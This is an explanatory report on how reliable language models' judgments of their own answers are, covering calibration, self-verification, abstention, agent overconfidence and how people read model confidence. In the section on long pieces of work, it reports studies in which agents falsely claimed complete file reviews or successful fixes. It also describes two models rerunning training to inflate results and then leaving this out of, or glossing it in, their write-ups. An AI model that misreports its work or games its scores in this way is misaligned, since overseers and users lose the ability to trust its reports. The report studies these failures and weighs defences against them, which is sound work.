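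When a response was more faithful than the average for its question, training gave it up to twice the usual weight, depending on how accurately the model predicted its faithfulness. Below-average responses got no extra weight, so a model couldn't benefit from correctly predicting that it would be unfaithful.

The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten datasets, using a faithfulness score from 0 to 1.

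| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with a prompt designed to help them. Small models can therefore learn to report their own firmness better than much larger models, and the skill transfers from factual questions to maths.

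But a perfectly faithful model can still lack any awareness of its errors. If it gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question, its faithful confidence is always 100%, whether it is right or wrong. For example, a model that always says Sydney is the capital of Australia would faithfully report 100% confidence, even though the capital is Canberra.

The two goals can even conflict. In Yax and colleagues' study, confidence that follows consistency is close to faithful, but it stays high when a model consistently makes the same mistake. A model that has learned it usually fails at a certain type of multiplication might state 10% confidence in an answer it gives every time. This confidence would be unfaithful, but much more useful to someone deciding whether to check the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, which is why their reward includes ordinary calibration.

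Faithful confidence is still useful because a user can judge from one reply whether asking again would probably produce a different answer. The main training signal also needs no answer key, so developers could use it on questions whose answers nobody knows. This signal can reveal guesses, but finding errors that a model makes every time requires outside information, such as graded answers to similar questions, a document or a different model.

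## How far to rely on a model's report about its own answers

A language model is usually worth believing when it says one of its answers is wrong, but the user learns little when it says an answer is right. Similarly, when coding agents report on long tasks, their admissions of failure tend to be accurate, but their claims of completion are often false. Readers do not correct for this, because longer explanations and confident wording increase their trust without helping them much to spot errors.

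### What a yes or a no is worth

When asked to verify its own trivia answers, Gemma 3 27B approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy was 75.5%, so out of 1,000 answers it would approve about 740 of the 755 right ones and 167 of the 245 wrong ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |

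An approved answer is right 82% of the time, little better than the 75.5% for an answer nobody asked the model to check. A rejected answer is wrong 84% of the time, up from 24.5%. The difference is easier to see in odds:

odds of right after approval = odds of right before × (0.98 / 0.68)

odds of wrong after rejection = odds of wrong before × (0.32 / 0.02)

Approval multiplies the odds by 1.4 and rejection by 16. (The second figure is rough. If the true rate of rejecting right answers were 1.5% or 2.5% instead of 2%, it would be about 21 or 13.)

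How far a verdict can be trusted also depends on how often the model answers correctly. The next table holds Gemma's approval rates fixed and varies only the model's accuracy. In practice the rates would change too, because harder questions produce different errors.

| Accuracy before checking | Approved answers that are right | Rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | 46% |
| 75.5% | 82% | 84% |
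| 50% | 59% | 94% |
| 20% | 26% | 98% |

At 95% accuracy, a user who discarded every answer the model rejected would lose more right answers than wrong ones. Rejection is still a good reason to check an answer, since 46% of rejected answers are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. At 20% accuracy, approval is almost no reason to trust an answer, because most approved answers are wrong.

The asymmetry between yes and no comes from Gemma's bias towards "yes". If its sensitivity stayed the same (d′ = 1.67) but its bias changed, the results for the same 1,000 answers would be roughly as follows.

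| Bias | Answers approved | Approved answers that are right | Rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "yes", as measured | 907 | 82% | 84% |
| Half as strong | 811 | 87% | 73% |
| None | 652 | 92% | 56% |
| Equally strong towards "no" | 235 | 98% | 32% |

If a model were biased toward rejecting its own answers, its approval would be informative and its rejection nearly meaningless. Admissions of error therefore deserve more trust than approvals only in models that rarely admit error. Gemma rarely does so on trivia, but a prompt that pushes a model to find fault could change that.

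Bias also depends on what the model is checking. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's criterion moved from −1.34 to −0.78 when it checked plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and to −0.14 when GPT-4o's wrong answers were unrelated. Gemma approved 31% of the plausible ones, so someone who tested it only on those would conclude that its approved answers are right 91% of the time. The approval rates have to be measured on the model's own mistakes.

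Whether the verdict should change what a user does depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that a check always finds and fixes an error. It is worth making if

chance of an error × cost of a missed error > cost of a check

An answer that Gemma approves is worth checking when missing an error would be more than about 5.4 times as bad as having to do the check. For an answer it rejects, the threshold is about 1.2 times. Between 1.2 and 5.4, only the rejected answers are worth checking. Above 5.4, which probably includes most medical and legal uses, every answer is worth checking, whatever the model's verdict.

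### What abstaining on low confidence gains

A system can also answer only when the model's confidence is high, without asking the model to judge its answer. Cacioli ranked the trivia answers of small open models by token probability and kept the top half. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, confident half | Accuracy, discarded half | Share of errors discarded |
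|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base model) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 22% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 34% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7% | 80.1% | 45% | 73% |

These are large gains, since discarding half the answers at random would have removed only half the errors. But nearly half of the answers that Gemma 2 would withhold are right.

Abstaining also changes which model is better. Gemma 2 is more accurate than Llama 3 8B Instruct when both answer everything, but less accurate when both answer only half the questions. A developer who chose by overall accuracy would pick the worse model for a system that can decline to answer.

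Across the four models in the study, the gain from abstaining exactly followed how informative their confidence was. Both figures come from the same answers and confidence values, so this match is less impressive than it sounds.

### Testing a model on the work it will do

An average over many subjects can hide a subject where confidence is almost uninformative. On the trivia questions, confidence removed 15% of the uncertainty about whether Gemma 2's answers were right, but this varied from 28% for popular culture to 8% for science and technology. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it ranged from 35% for sports to 14% for science and technology. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models.

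The subjects in which models judge themselves badly seem to depend on the questions, the model and the measure of confidence. In Cacioli's MMLU test, the order of the subjects was hardly reproducible. Results from one test are therefore a poor guide to another, and models do not necessarily judge themselves badly in science every time.

A model's self-assessment may be accurate for separate skills but not for tasks that combine them. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) gave 16 models 112 tasks that each needed two kinds of skill, such as spatial and temporal reasoning. Every model had average confidence above 73% but accuracy below 54%. One possible reason is that a model with a 70% chance of success on each of two independent parts has only a 49% chance of getting both right.

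A useful test of a model's reports about its own answers needs questions like those the model will face, answers marked right or wrong, and enough questions to produce a fair number of errors. If the model approves 68% of 100 wrong answers, that rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. A model that is right 95% of the time would give about 100 wrong answers in 2,000 questions.

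### Whether models act on what they can tell

*MIRROR* also tests whether models use self-assessment to decide what to do. Its 597 agent tasks each have two parts from different domains. A domain counts as weak if the model's accuracy on earlier questions was below its own median. A confident failure is a part in a weak domain that the model attempts without using a tool or asking for help, and gets wrong.

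| Condition | Confident failures in weak domains |
|---|---|
| No information about its own accuracy | 60.0% |
| Sees its own test scores | 60.5% |
| Sees its scores, with an instruction to use them | 51.4% |
| A separate program decides what to send elsewhere | 14.3% |

Showing models their scores made no difference, but adding an instruction lowered failures by nine points. The separate program lowered them much further. Wang concludes that safer agents need external control more than better self-knowledge.

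The 14.3% overstates what such a program achieves, because a model can't fail on work that the program takes away from it. About 61% of the parts the program sent elsewhere would have failed, close to the 60% failure rate in weak domains overall, so the program could identify weak domains but not the individual errors within them. When the helper that took this work was right only half the time, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%.

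The paper also makes the broad claim that a model's calibration gap hardly predicts its failures. This gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when it must bet on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely, so it does not compare confidence with accuracy. The gap's correlation with failure is −0.04 after controlling for accuracy, whereas accuracy itself has a correlation of −0.39. The result shows that accuracy matters for agent tasks, but it provides almost no evidence about whether error awareness does.

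A comparison in the appendix is stronger evidence against relying on confidence. Wang used the models' confidence to choose 48.4% of the work to send elsewhere. This removed 49.8% of the confident failures, while choosing at random would have removed about 48.4%. Choosing by agreement between repeated answers removed 48.9%. But on Cacioli's trivia questions, discarding the less confident half removed 73–79% of the errors. The two studies used different models and measures of confidence, so we can't tell from them why confidence worked on trivia and not in the agent tasks.

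Models also seem to learn little from being told how they did. Wang gave 15 models feedback on their performance in one domain, then compared their later bets there with their bets in an unrelated domain. For most models, the difference was close to zero. For three it was exactly zero, which would happen if they placed the same bet every time, so the test may have missed some learning that didn't affect their bets.

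Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a related study by Trent Cash and colleagues, in which people and older chatbots estimated their scores before and after several tasks. People tended to lower their estimates after doing worse than expected, but the chatbots did not. In a drawing-recognition game, Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated its score at 14. Cash still recommends asking chatbots how confident they are, because low stated confidence is a good reason to distrust an answer.

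The case for relying on a model's self-assessment is strongest when a separate system reads the model's confidence and applies a tested threshold, and much weaker when the model has to decide for itself when to stop or ask for help.

### Reports on long pieces of work

Agents often overestimate their chance of completing a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents succeeded 22% of the time but predicted a 77% success rate. Agents tended to separate successes from failures less well when reviewing finished work than when predicting the outcome beforehand, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. An ordinary review may help so little partly because models are more confident in text presented as their own.

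An agent's report on a long task also includes claims about what it did. To report whether it opened a file, the agent can check its own record, without judging whether its answer is right. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of such claims in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review sets of files that fitted within the models' input limits, for a total of 1,140 reviews. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's input.

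| Model | Read part of every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading, and 409 falsely claimed to be full reviews. Even if all 366 complete reviews also made that claim, it was true at most 47% of the time. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file, so the claims concealed real omissions.

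The problem also occurs in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69% overstated success. One agent reported that it had fixed a database error, but the user restarted the server and saw the same error. The agent then found that its code was discarding every database instruction because each one began with a comment.

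Dealing with a false claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. These figures cover only claims that a user caught and the agent admitted were false, so they exclude false claims that nobody noticed.

In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, admissions of failure or partial completion were more reliable than claims of completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 admissions, and all nine unsupported reports claimed completion. With only 21 admissions, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as 16%, but the pattern matches Gemma's verdicts. In one unsupported report, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its final program produced the required output on two test cases, although it had never run that version.

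Models sometimes notice a problem with their work and still give a misleading report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a better training method. Both repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show they recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that some runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up.

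In these cases, the warning appeared in the models' working but not in their reports, so better error awareness alone would not have fixed the problem. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent, but whatever the cause, researchers had to check every finding.

Judging whether finished research is good enough is harder than recording what happened. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports on agents that worked on two unpublished research questions for six days. The agents completed all the engineering, but the scientists behind the original papers rejected both results. The agents repeatedly made mistakes, including misjudging what makes research publishable. The study covers only two cases, although a second model and set-up reproduced the failures.

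### How readers take a model's confidence

A model's token probabilities are a better guide to which of its answers are right than the judgments of people who read its explanations. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from three older models and asked how likely each was to be correct. The AUROC was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities and 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. The difference may be slightly exaggerated, because the published AUROC formula gives no credit for ties and the readers' estimates probably had more ties than the token probabilities.

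Readers trusted answers most when they included "I am sure", less with "I am somewhat sure", and least with "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them identify errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which an answer's wording happened to match the model's token probability. Here, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they were no better at answering the questions themselves, because most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer. When readers changed a model's answer, their new answers were right 33% of the time, while the answers they replaced were right 39% of the time.

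*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an earlier study with a similar result, in which showing people confidence scores made them accept high-confidence advice more often. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A warning helps most when the person receiving it has another way to find the right answer.

Showing more detail about uncertainty does not solve this. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

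| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the model | Opened a link | Searched the web | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| For each word | 73% | no clear change | no clear change | 65% |
| For each step of the argument | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| For the whole answer | 66% | no clear change | no clear change | 62% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Marking doubtful words made people agree with the model more, and marking doubtful steps made them check less. Some people apparently relied on the markings instead of checking for themselves. The model's uncertainty scores may also have been too inaccurate to help, since the researchers deliberately did not select good ones.

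Explanations seem to help a reader only if they add something the reader could not work out alone. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the model's explanation. With about 150 judgements in each condition, the difference doesn't show that explanations did harm, but they clearly didn't help much. When weaker language models judged answers without reasoning first, seeing the explanation raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%.

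Zhu and colleagues also found that explanations from more accurate models were often worse at exposing errors. This may be partly because the judges were small commercial models, which had to find the remaining mistakes of much stronger ones. Comparing one model at different stages of training is cleaner. The judges saw explanations for wrong answers by Tülu 3.1 8B to grade-school maths problems, which they had accepted when they saw only the answer. They caught 72% of these errors after the model's supervised fine-tuning but 60% after its preference training. The set of wrong answers also changed between the two stages, so more convincing writing may not explain the whole drop.

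People's own confidence is also a poor safeguard. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with a model's explanations or retrieved documents had an average confidence above 0.6 even when they were wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI displayed high certainty, but the kind of explanation did not affect their confidence.

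### Alternatives to asking the model

| Method | Main cost | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a verdict or confidence | One short reply | Errors the model finds convincing |
| Read the token probabilities | Almost nothing, if the provider supplies them | Confident errors |
| Sample several answers | One full run per sample | Errors the model repeats |
| Train a probe on internal activations | Access to the model's weights and many marked answers | Errors unlike those in its training data |
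| Check against a record, document or another model | A second system or a person's time | Errors the outside source does not reveal |

Token probabilities are often the easiest measure of confidence to try first. For Gemma 3 27B's trivia answers, they separated right from wrong about as well as stated confidence did (AUROC 0.76 against 0.74). They were less well calibrated (ECE 0.20 against 0.13), but adjusting them using answers already marked right or wrong can correct that. Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and a final answer's probabilities can be misleading when it follows long reasoning.

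Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one. It seems to suit maths better than factual questions. Zhu and colleagues had a model compare an explanation with several other attempts and rewrite it to point out disagreements. They measured how often judges then identified right and wrong answers correctly, giving easy and hard cases equal weight. The score rose by 2 to 8 percentage points on maths problems, but changed by between −7 and +4 points on factual questions. They argue that the results differ because contradictory calculations expose a mistake, whereas a factual claim still has to be checked against an outside source.

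A probe can recover information missing from a model's stated confidence, as one did for Gemma 3 4B's trivia answers. Once trained, it takes very little compute to run. Its main weakness is that a developer has to retrain or at least retest it when the model or task changes, and users of closed models can't build one.

Outside checking can find errors that the model's own confidence would not reveal. When Zhu and colleagues used a stronger model to check each factual claim and marked the doubtful ones in the explanation, the judges' score rose by 3 to 9 points on factual questions. Rewording only the model's least confident explanations to sound unsure gave no consistent benefit over rewording all of them.

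The best outside source for checking an agent's report on its work is usually the record of its actions. Yang and colleagues built a checker from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with that record. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to finding faithful and unfaithful reports and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Since both tests used the same model, the gain came from telling the checker what to compare.

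Records have limits too. The records lacked enough evidence to settle 56 of the 395 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues collected. A record may show that an agent's test passed, but not that the test covered what the user cared about.

These methods work best in combination, because checking every answer takes a lot of time and the answers a model rejects are a good place to start. A person with time to check 93 of Gemma's 1,000 answers would find only about 23 errors by choosing at random, but about 78 by checking the ones Gemma rejected. Gemma approved the other 167 wrong answers, so finding them requires a different signal. A random sample of the approved answers should also get an outside check, to estimate how many errors are getting through.
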